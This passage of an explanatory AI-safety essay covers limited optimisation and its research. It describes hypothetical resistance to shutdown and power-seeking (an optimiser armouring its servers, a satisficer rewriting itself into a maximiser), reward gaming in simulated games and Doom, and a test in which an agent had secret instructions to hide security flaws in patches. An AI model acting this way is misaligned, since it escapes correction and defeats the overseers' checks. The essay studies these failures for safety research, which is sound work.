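In the comments on the dialogue, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. He thought the argument clearly failed for winning a chess game against a grandmaster, very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and probably failed for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant that it worked for taking over the galaxy. His intermediate cases were founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem. The argument has the same structure in every case, so something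 else must explain why curing cancer would be more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

One answer is that curing cancer requires a lot of agency from people, meaning roughly the ability and motivation to pursue large goals over a long time. Ngo replied that people are badly optimised for abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess, and that a system with less agency than a person might beat them at cancer research too. He accepted that Yudkowsky had intuitions about where to draw the line, but said he didn't understand them.

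Several readers tried to draw the distinction. One pointed out that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous even at chess. It might gather computers to check its work for mistakes, armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off, and drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed, but said he was asking about the first AI able to do each task. A highly intelligent and agentic system is likely to do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behaviour is little help in working out which tasks require such a system.

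Another reader thought safety depended on how easy a task was and how isolated it was from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a company are both hard, but only the proof is isolated. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times it. A third reader suggested that a program might build a billion-dollar company just by trading shares well. But a company that had to sell a real product against established competitors would need a system that could outwit them, and such a system might soon infer that it could outwit people in general.

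Ngo hoped that training could make an AI much better at science than at seizing power. He argued that evolution had shaped humans more for building civilisations than for mathematics, so they took over the world before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that training could shape an AI the other way. He accepted that a sufficiently general system could eventually both do science and seize power. Yudkowsky doubted that training would keep the two abilities apart for long, and compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones.

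The two men disagreed less about mathematics. In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky said someone could plausibly build a non-agentic, superhuman prover of formal theorems. If a machine-readable proof could save the world, he thought building such a prover would be the obvious line of research. He thought science was more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to model the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for set-ups that produce particular effects. A system that only analysed data it had not helped collect would fall somewhere between mathematics and active science.

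Going by the made-up numbers, one place to draw Ngo's line for a system that starts from ordinary human proposals is where careful methods succeed so rarely that most successes come from ruthless ones. Tasks beyond that point are dangerous. Where a task falls depends on the state of medicine as well as on the AI. Curing every cancer within a year may cross the line, though curing one more type of infection may not.

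### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis was a standard example in AI safety long before Ngo used it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a version of Minsky's example in which the agent turns the whole solar system into computers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

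On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

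Ngo was right about this task, at least in practice. An AI has now produced a proof that people could use without catastrophe, so the task doesn't require a system that seizes resources on a planetary scale.

The proof also shows when people can safely use an output that they can't read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians trust the proof anyway, because a fairly small program can check each step and experts had carefully vetted the statement being proved. A plan to cure cancer has neither advantage, because no program can confirm that the plan will harm nobody, and the words "cure cancer" leave out nearly everything else that people want. So we can learn little from the proof about the tasks in the middle of Ngo's list.

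Checking the output also tells us little about the search that produced it. In Minsky's example, the proof is harmless, but the search for it causes the harm. A proof checker would accept the same file even if the machine had turned a planet into computers to produce it.

People also guided much of the work, so the result is better evidence about a strong model working with an expert than about one pursuing a goal on its own. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine* on the months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes patient prompting of a model that Anthropic had not released. In the announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to a situation resembling a simpler problem they had studied, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

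Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the process could go further. His relative optimism about theorem provers in 2021 was about systems whose abilities might stay within mathematics, whereas Claude is a general language model.

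Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right but also takes seriously the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is reassured that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Ngo hoped for this order, but Snider attributes it to luck because the companies are also training their models for autonomy.

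### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate how likely statements about it are to be true, without pursuing goals in it. Bengio's non-profit organisation LawZero has since developed the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could produce a "disinterested" predictor, one with no preference about which outcomes its predictions cause.

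They believe current language models can pick up unwanted goals in two ways. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence people. The new design tries to avoid both.

To discourage imitation, the developers would label all the training data. Most text would go in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations would go in as facts. The system would also have to estimate whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why someone made it. A user could then ask whether the Earth is accelerating upwards and get the probability that it is, which may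 be very different from the probability that somebody would say so. Bengio and colleagues list what this labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

The predictor's target is a conditional probability:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the fixed set of labelled data, and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before the system has seen any data. The prior gives more probability to simpler causal explanations, much as AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. Together, the prior and the data determine the right answer to every question, regardless of what anyone wants to happen.

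For the predictor to have no stake in outcomes, its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward it, penalise it or choose between versions of it because of what happens after they release its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning towards future events, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. Later events may enter the data for a new round of training, but only as ordinary records. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, just as an economist can forecast the effects of an economic forecast.

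Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of fit to the training objective, measured under the distribution from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

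They expect R to be tiny because the bound covers only harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. A dangerous predictor would have to keep underestimating the harm across many related questions, in ways that fit together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for bringing about a harmful outcome. But the proof assumes a limit on C, which consequence-invariance makes plausible but does not guarantee. A search process hidden inside the network could still steer the answers that matter for safety.

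Wentworth's character uses a similar kind of counting and reaches a gloomier conclusion. He argues that dangerous plans are common among plans that work, whereas Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare among predictors that fit the data equally well. Both could be right, because ruthlessness can make a cure more likely to work, but a coordinated pattern of lies doesn't help to explain a fixed set of observations. The weak point in Bengio and colleagues' argument is the assumption that real training finds predictors similar to typical ones that fit the data equally well. Mathematics alone can't establish this, and so far the case for it is theoretical. They suggest that experiments on existing language models, retrained with their objective and labelled data, could provide some evidence.

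### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict, so more than one forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a predictor announces the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 10%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and its chance of failing is 10%. If it announces 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank's chance of failing is 99%.

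The second forecast would even look more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0099 compared with 0.09 for the first, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Developers who kept whichever version of the predictor did best after release would therefore favour the one that ruins the bank. Consequence-invariant training removes this pressure, but the system still has to announce a forecast.

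Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should treat the announcement as an action. The surrounding code queries the predictor for the probability that the bank will fail if the system announces 10%, then repeats the query for other figures. Each query has a single correct answer. If several announcements would turn out to be accurate, the code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the safest.

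Sometimes no announcement would be accurate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, which cuts the real chance to 10%. Otherwise they crowd onto it, which raises the real chance to 90%. The code then picks the announcement with the smallest error, 50%, which is still wrong by 40 percentage points.

Under this reply, the system still chooses an outcome, but the choice is made in code that people can read. When it announces 10% to spare the bank, it is choosing a future. With only two candidates, that choice is a weak form of selection and easy to check. A long economic report might have thousands of self-consistent versions, each leading to a different year for the economy. The rule for choosing between them would then be a target like any other.

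### Searching over a predictor's answers

Users can also do the selecting. Someone could ask the predictor how likely a disease is to disappear within ten years if people follow a certain plan, repeat this for a million plans, and keep the one with the highest probability. Even if the predictor reports its actual estimates and isn't optimising for any outcome, the user has built a planner with the predictor as its world model and the disappearance of the disease as its target. On the earlier numbers, the selected plan would almost certainly be ruthless.

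Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor inside an agent. The scope of their paper excludes both deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that developers build on the predictor. As a partial answer, they propose a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how likely certain specified harms are if the system releases an answer or allows an action, and how likely they are if it holds back. The system holds back if going ahead would multiply the odds of harm by more than a set factor. For example, if releasing a plan would raise the chance of mass deaths from 0.1% to 5%, the odds would rise about 53-fold, and a guardrail that allowed the odds to double at most would block the plan.

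This is more promising than asking people to read the plans, because the knowledge that helps the predictor forecast cures also helps it forecast deaths. But a wide enough search will find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one in 10,000 ruthless plans. If a search covers a million proposals and about ten are ruthless, it has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of finding a ruthless plan that passes. With the same proportion of ruthless plans, a search through a billion proposals has about a 63% chance. The guardrail also checks only for harms that someone has specified.

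Anyone who controls the code can leave the guardrail out. Yudkowsky similarly told Ngo in 2021 that a planner for imaginary situations is one line of code away from being dangerous.

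## Limited optimisers: quantilisers, penalties and impact measures

A wide enough search will find a guardrail's mistakes, so an obvious response is to search less hard. Researchers have proposed several ways to make a system stop short of the best-scoring option. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in how much useful ability the system loses.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in 1956 for searching through alternatives until one is good enough. A route planner would satisfice if it returned any route under 15 minutes. The canal road and the schoolyard both qualify, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other, so the choice may depend on which one the search reaches first.

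Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to change its own code may be as dangerous as a maximiser. The satisficer in his example aims for an expected total of nine paperclips, which it can reach by, for instance, being 90% sure of having made ten. Turning itself into a paperclip maximiser is one way to meet that target, and may be easier than working out a complicated plan, since a maximiser can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position.

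A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and expect nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss. She wouldn't need to if she could commit to a strategy in advance, but then she would already be acting like a maximiser.

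Other readers blamed Armstrong's definition, arguing that if the value of paperclips stops rising at nine, Sally gains nothing by holding out for ten. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded target, which might obsessively recount the paperclips it already has. The AI that flooded a room to be 99.99% sure of a full cauldron had such a target. One reader suggested that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because modest demands meet less opposition. That seems right for many tasks, but nothing in the definition excludes the extreme plan. Designers can set the threshold as high as they like, so satisficing reduces capability very little and provides little assurance of safety.

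### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser as a way to choose among the good-enough options, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. To build one with q = 0.01, a programmer could draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, score them and pick one of the best 100 at random. With q = 1 the system imitates people, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser over the things people might do.

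The attraction is a guarantee about harms that nobody has listed. Let p₀(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser throws away all but a share q of the base distribution and rescales what remains, which divides each remaining probability by q. So Q(a) is never more than p₀(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

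Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (p₀(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p₀(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from imitating the people in the base distribution. If those people cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 times. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%.

The quantiliser also has the highest expected score of any rule that satisfies this bound for every possible cost. Such a rule can't choose any action a with probability greater than p₀(a)/q. It therefore maximises its expected score by giving the top-scoring actions that much probability until the total reaches one, which is what a quantiliser does.

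Conditioning on an event of probability q has the same bound, because it divides the probability of every future it keeps by q. The Outcome Pump's mild yes/no wish therefore made no accident more than about 91 times as likely. With a graded wish, the bound is one divided by the chance that a run avoids a reset. Under the steepest setting that chance was about one in a million, so the bound was about a million and the explosion could become almost certain.

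A quantiliser that ranked the same futures by distance, with q = 0.01, would choose the firefighter 99.99% of the time. The explosion would still rank first, but it would make up only one ten-thousandth of the top 1%. The steepness of the score makes no difference because a quantiliser uses the score only to rank options. The choice of q also fixes the strength of selection in advance, at about 6.6 bits here, whereas the strength of a condition like "under 10 minutes" depends on how rare fast routes are.

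### The price of the bound

The ceiling applies to good outcomes too. If researchers' careful plans cure a disease one time in 10 million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will cure it with a careful plan at most one time in 100,000. Making a cure likely would take a q of about one in 10 million, and at that level a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already sometimes do well.

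Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar view of limited optimisation in general. It argues that limiting optimisation is likely to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts planning and execution everywhere, and that the added safety would probably not be worth the loss. The paper is more favourable to training that looks only a short way ahead, which need not hurt performance over short periods.

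Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is informative. He splits true performance into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can only reduce performance, and reduces the human demonstrators' performance by k on average, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10. If the hidden part can also add value without limit, the guarantee no longer holds, because large hidden benefits may have offset large hidden harms in the demonstrators' behaviour, and a quantiliser might keep the harms and drop the benefits.

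Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated games with deliberately poor scores. One was Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a finish line, and the score counted only how far right the car was. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep hopping and cover ground. The third was video pinball, where an agent can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. A standard reinforcement learner exploited the score in all three games. The car sat on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward until it fell over.

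The quantilisers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human games, had better true performance than the reinforcement learner every time. Compared with plain imitation of all the human games, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. In this small test, much of the protection seems to have come from copying people.

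Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes six choices, a particular sequence of actions can become a million times more likely than it would be if people were choosing. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Each trade is ordinary, but a long enough sequence could encode a computer virus on any machine that records the trades as ones and zeros. A designer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once to the whole sequence, but then a single limit set by q applies to everything the system ever does.

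MIRI suggests that a quantiliser could escape Armstrong's objection, because people rarely respond to a task by building a maximiser. If one base action in a billion builds a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will build one at most one time in 10 million. This argument would be less reassuring if the base distribution came from programmers who routinely hand their work to AI agents.

A uniform distribution over all possible actions would too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilisers among other decision rules. In the earlier example with one end state on the left and three on the right, a quantiliser that picks at random from the better half of the four states goes right three times in four, as often as a maximiser does. Quantilising instead of maximising made no difference there because the base distribution did not reflect any human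 caution.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be fine even if nobody has inspected it. The paper then asks where a trusted heap would come from. For developers of language models, a partial answer is the base model, which has learned to predict a great deal of human writing.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

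The usual penalty for moving a language model away from its base model turns reinforcement learning into the soft form of conditioning, as Korbak and colleagues showed. The proof is short. Write p₀(x) for the base model's probability of text x, π(x) for the trained model's, r(x) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/p₀(x))

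where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now take the soft form of conditioning as a candidate:

p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the first equation leaves

J = β · log Z − β · Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/p\*(x))

The remaining sum is the divergence of the trained model from the candidate. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals p\*.

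The pump's steepest setting for the fire has the same form, with a β of about 4.3 metres. For a yes/no requirement, such as never swearing, Korbak and colleagues describe a version that removes the texts that break it and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A developer can get the same effect by rejection sampling, as the pump does.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, no text can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. This bound corresponds to 1/q for a quantiliser. With R = 1, it is about 148 when β is 0.2 and about 485 million when β is 0.05. If rewards have no upper limit, there is no such bound.

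Limiting the divergence itself is a weaker safeguard than a quantiliser, because divergence is an average. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Another model with the same divergence, all of it from making that disaster more likely, could cause it 38% of the time if the reward for doing so were high enough.

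Penalising divergence from the base model gives up some reward but keeps the base model's fluency and variety. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and others that reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues said in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (October 2024) that all cutting-edge language models had this kind of penalty. Researchers were still using the objective in 2026. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, proves the same result for whole sequences of an agent's actions. It's unclear how many of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 were trained with the objective. A model can also stay near its base without an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that stopping the training at a chosen divergence often works about as well, and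 that a common training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, already limits how far the model moves at each step.

### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether staying close to the base model protects against mistakes in the reward. They treated the reward as true value plus an error, and found that the answer depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls as their size grows. Errors are heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

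An error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while one that exceeds t with probability e^(−t) is light-tailed. If training raises the probability of an error larger than t to 10/t, the average reward increases by at least 10 for any large t.

| Errors larger than | New probability | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
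| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

The gain always requires about 10 nats if the tail is light, but if the tail is heavy, a model can get the same gain using almost none by exploiting larger and rarer errors. It then produces ordinary text nearly all the time and, very occasionally, an output whose reward is far too high. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can grow without limit this way while the true value stays no better than the base model's, provided the true value is light-tailed.

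They reach a similar result for conditioning. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding higher and higher reward eventually leaves true value where it started. If the error is independent and very light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, demanding more reward keeps increasing true value.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most results looked light-tailed, though the medium model's scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so the low-divergence exploit in the table was not available. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and newer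 reward models could behave differently.

The theorem also shows only that such bad models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely produce other models. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. But when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, an agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

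Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the errors are related to true value. If large errors occur only among mediocre answers, selecting for very high scores can produce mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think something like this may explain why real models get worse when developers optimise a reward model too hard. They conclude that the penalty alone can't account for the success so far of training with reward models.

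### What an imitator can't rule out

Even a well-chosen penalty keeps a model close only to the base model, which only approximates people. Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap between the two matters more as the optimiser gets stronger. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a 1% chance because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. An agent that does it 1% of the time has not diverged from the imitator, but its divergence from people is infinite because they never do it.

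Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weights every possible program by its length, as AIXI does. For each program that predicts what people do, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new kind of event, then pursues reward. Both programs fit all the data equally well, so the imitator must give the second one some weight. If the switch adds 30 bits, that weight is about a billionth of the first program's. An agent could therefore follow the second program for the rest of its life and incur a total penalty of about 21 nats.

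More data barely helps, because as the dataset grows, the simplest events that haven't happened yet become only slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They looked for a mild version of the problem in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral, and earned reward when a second model judged the student's replies positive in tone. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

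With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the second model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, apparently higher than the agent could expect from talking. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silences. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted towards silence, but less completely. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time.

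An allowed divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so a small divergence per word can be misleading.

Mixtral is weak by current standards, and silence is far less harmful than a catastrophe. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would avoid, but it doesn't test whether a stronger agent's simplest option would be to seize control of its reward.

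Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every model of people that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If three models give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, its probability is 0. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Staying near this imitator is at least as strict as staying near the people, as long as the true model is among those considered. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. The agent would also have to wait for help at times, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to be only moderately superhuman.

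### Penalising side effects

Impact measures penalise an action for how much it changes the world, whether or not people would have taken that action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features is a reason to use them, since a robot that leaves everything outside its target unchanged can't sacrifice those things for a higher score. The difficulty is measuring change without listing everything that matters.

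Turner and his colleagues proposed one method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which needn't resemble what people want, and a default action such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the definition:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, a₀ is the default action, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i from then on. The agent's new reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, with the penalty first divided by a scale such as the sum of the Qᵢ values for the default action. The hope is that an action with large effects on things people care about will also change how well the agent could pursue many other goals.

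Suppose the AI with the cauldron has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor dry and owning machines, and can attain a value of 10 on each if it does nothing. Pouring in four buckets lowers the attainable value for the dry floor to 9.9, for a scaled penalty of 0.005. Building helper machines and flooding the room lowers that value to 0 and raises the one for owning machines to 30, for a scaled penalty of 1.5. The machines raise the chance of a full cauldron only from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the buckets are the better plan for any λ above about 0.0006. If λ exceeds about 200, the AI leaves the cauldron empty.

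The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from gathering power. It can also discourage resistance to shutdown. If doing nothing would let someone switch the agent off, disabling the switch greatly changes what the agent could achieve, so the penalty is large.

This approach has several weaknesses. If the auxiliary goals in the example had concerned only the oven's temperature, the AI would have incurred no penalty for flooding the room. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, for instance for a car on a motorway. The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike, so an agent restricted to small changes can't do much good. Overman and Bayati add that the original method requires the agent to work out how well it could do on every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harm.

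Their own method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers and adjusts λ as the agent works:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so λ settles only when about one action in 20 is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm eventually falls to α or below, however the situations arise, as long as the default action is always harmless.

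They tried this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games in which players can lie, steal and betray people to get ahead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Each figure is an average over ten games of 100 steps.

| Rule | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
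| Accept 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Accept 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Accept 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest setting cut violations by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. Rewards varied a lot between games, so small differences mean little. Another copy of Sonnet counted the violations, and the method received its counts immediately after each action, which makes the test easier than most real uses.

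Making the choice safer lowered the success rate far more in a test on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems but let a flaw through 55% of the time. When the accepted rate of flaws was set at 5%, flaws got through 5% of the time and the success rate fell to 14.3%, barely above the 12% from always choosing the least thorough patch.

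The rule for adjusting λ also relaxes when no harm occurs, and keeps relaxing until harm occurs at about the accepted rate. That may be reasonable for rude remarks or faulty patches, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, where the first harmful action could leave no chance to learn from it.

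## Planners that use learned world models

Unlike AIXI, which considers every possible program, a working planner searches with a world model learned from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using such a model to choose actions. A planner can query the model when it makes a decision and compare the predicted results of many plans. Developers can also train a policy on experience simulated by the model, and the policy may then act without using the model again. Either way, a plan can fail even with a good target, because the model may predict an attractive future that the plan would not bring about.

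### The planning loop

A wheeled robot, for example, might have to reach its charging dock. It has five possible actions (forward, back, left, right and wait), each lasting half a second, and plans ten actions ahead. That makes nearly 10 million possible plans, so the planner checks only a sample of them.

1. The planner proposes 1,000 ten-action plans at random.
2. The world model predicts the state of the room after each action in each plan.
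3. A cost function scores the predictions, here by how far the robot ends up from the dock.
4. The planner keeps the 50 cheapest plans, proposes 1,000 new ones that resemble them, and repeats this a few times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and discards the rest.
6. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again from there.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build human-level AI around it. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he recommends it over reinforcement learning, which he would keep for correcting the model or the cost estimates when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

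The robot discards nine of its ten actions because predictions get worse the further ahead they go. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a significant error, a ten-step prediction holds 90% of the time and a hundred-step prediction 37%. LeCun uses the same formula, (1 − e)^n, to argue that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers, but it applies equally to a long chain of imagined states. The planner compensates by observing the world again after every action. Language models can also check and correct their work, so the formula overstates how often either will fail. Observing again helps less when the first action does irreversible damage.

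### Winning in the model, losing in the game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a level of the video game Doom. In this level, monsters across the room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

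Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The two networks together formed a playable imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the imitation, and moved it to the real game.

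In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some games. It also moved in ways that made fireballs vanish as they started to form. Neither trick works in Doom. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, concludes that an agent trained in a world model optimises against the quirks of a neural network.

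They addressed this by adding randomness to the model's predictions. The model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how randomly it picks among them. A trick that depends on the model responding in one exact way stops working when the response varies. They trained a controller at each of five temperature settings and compared its average score in the model with its average score in the real game.

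| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that scored highest in the model did worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. The best score in the real game was 1,092, above the public leaderboard's top score of 820. Adding still more noise made the model too hard to learn from, although the controller trained at 1.30 scored much more consistently from game to game.

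The top row partly reflects a simpler fault than cheating. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so the controller didn't need to exploit anything and couldn't learn to dodge. The table therefore shows how misleading a score inside a model can be, but not how much of the gap came from exploits.

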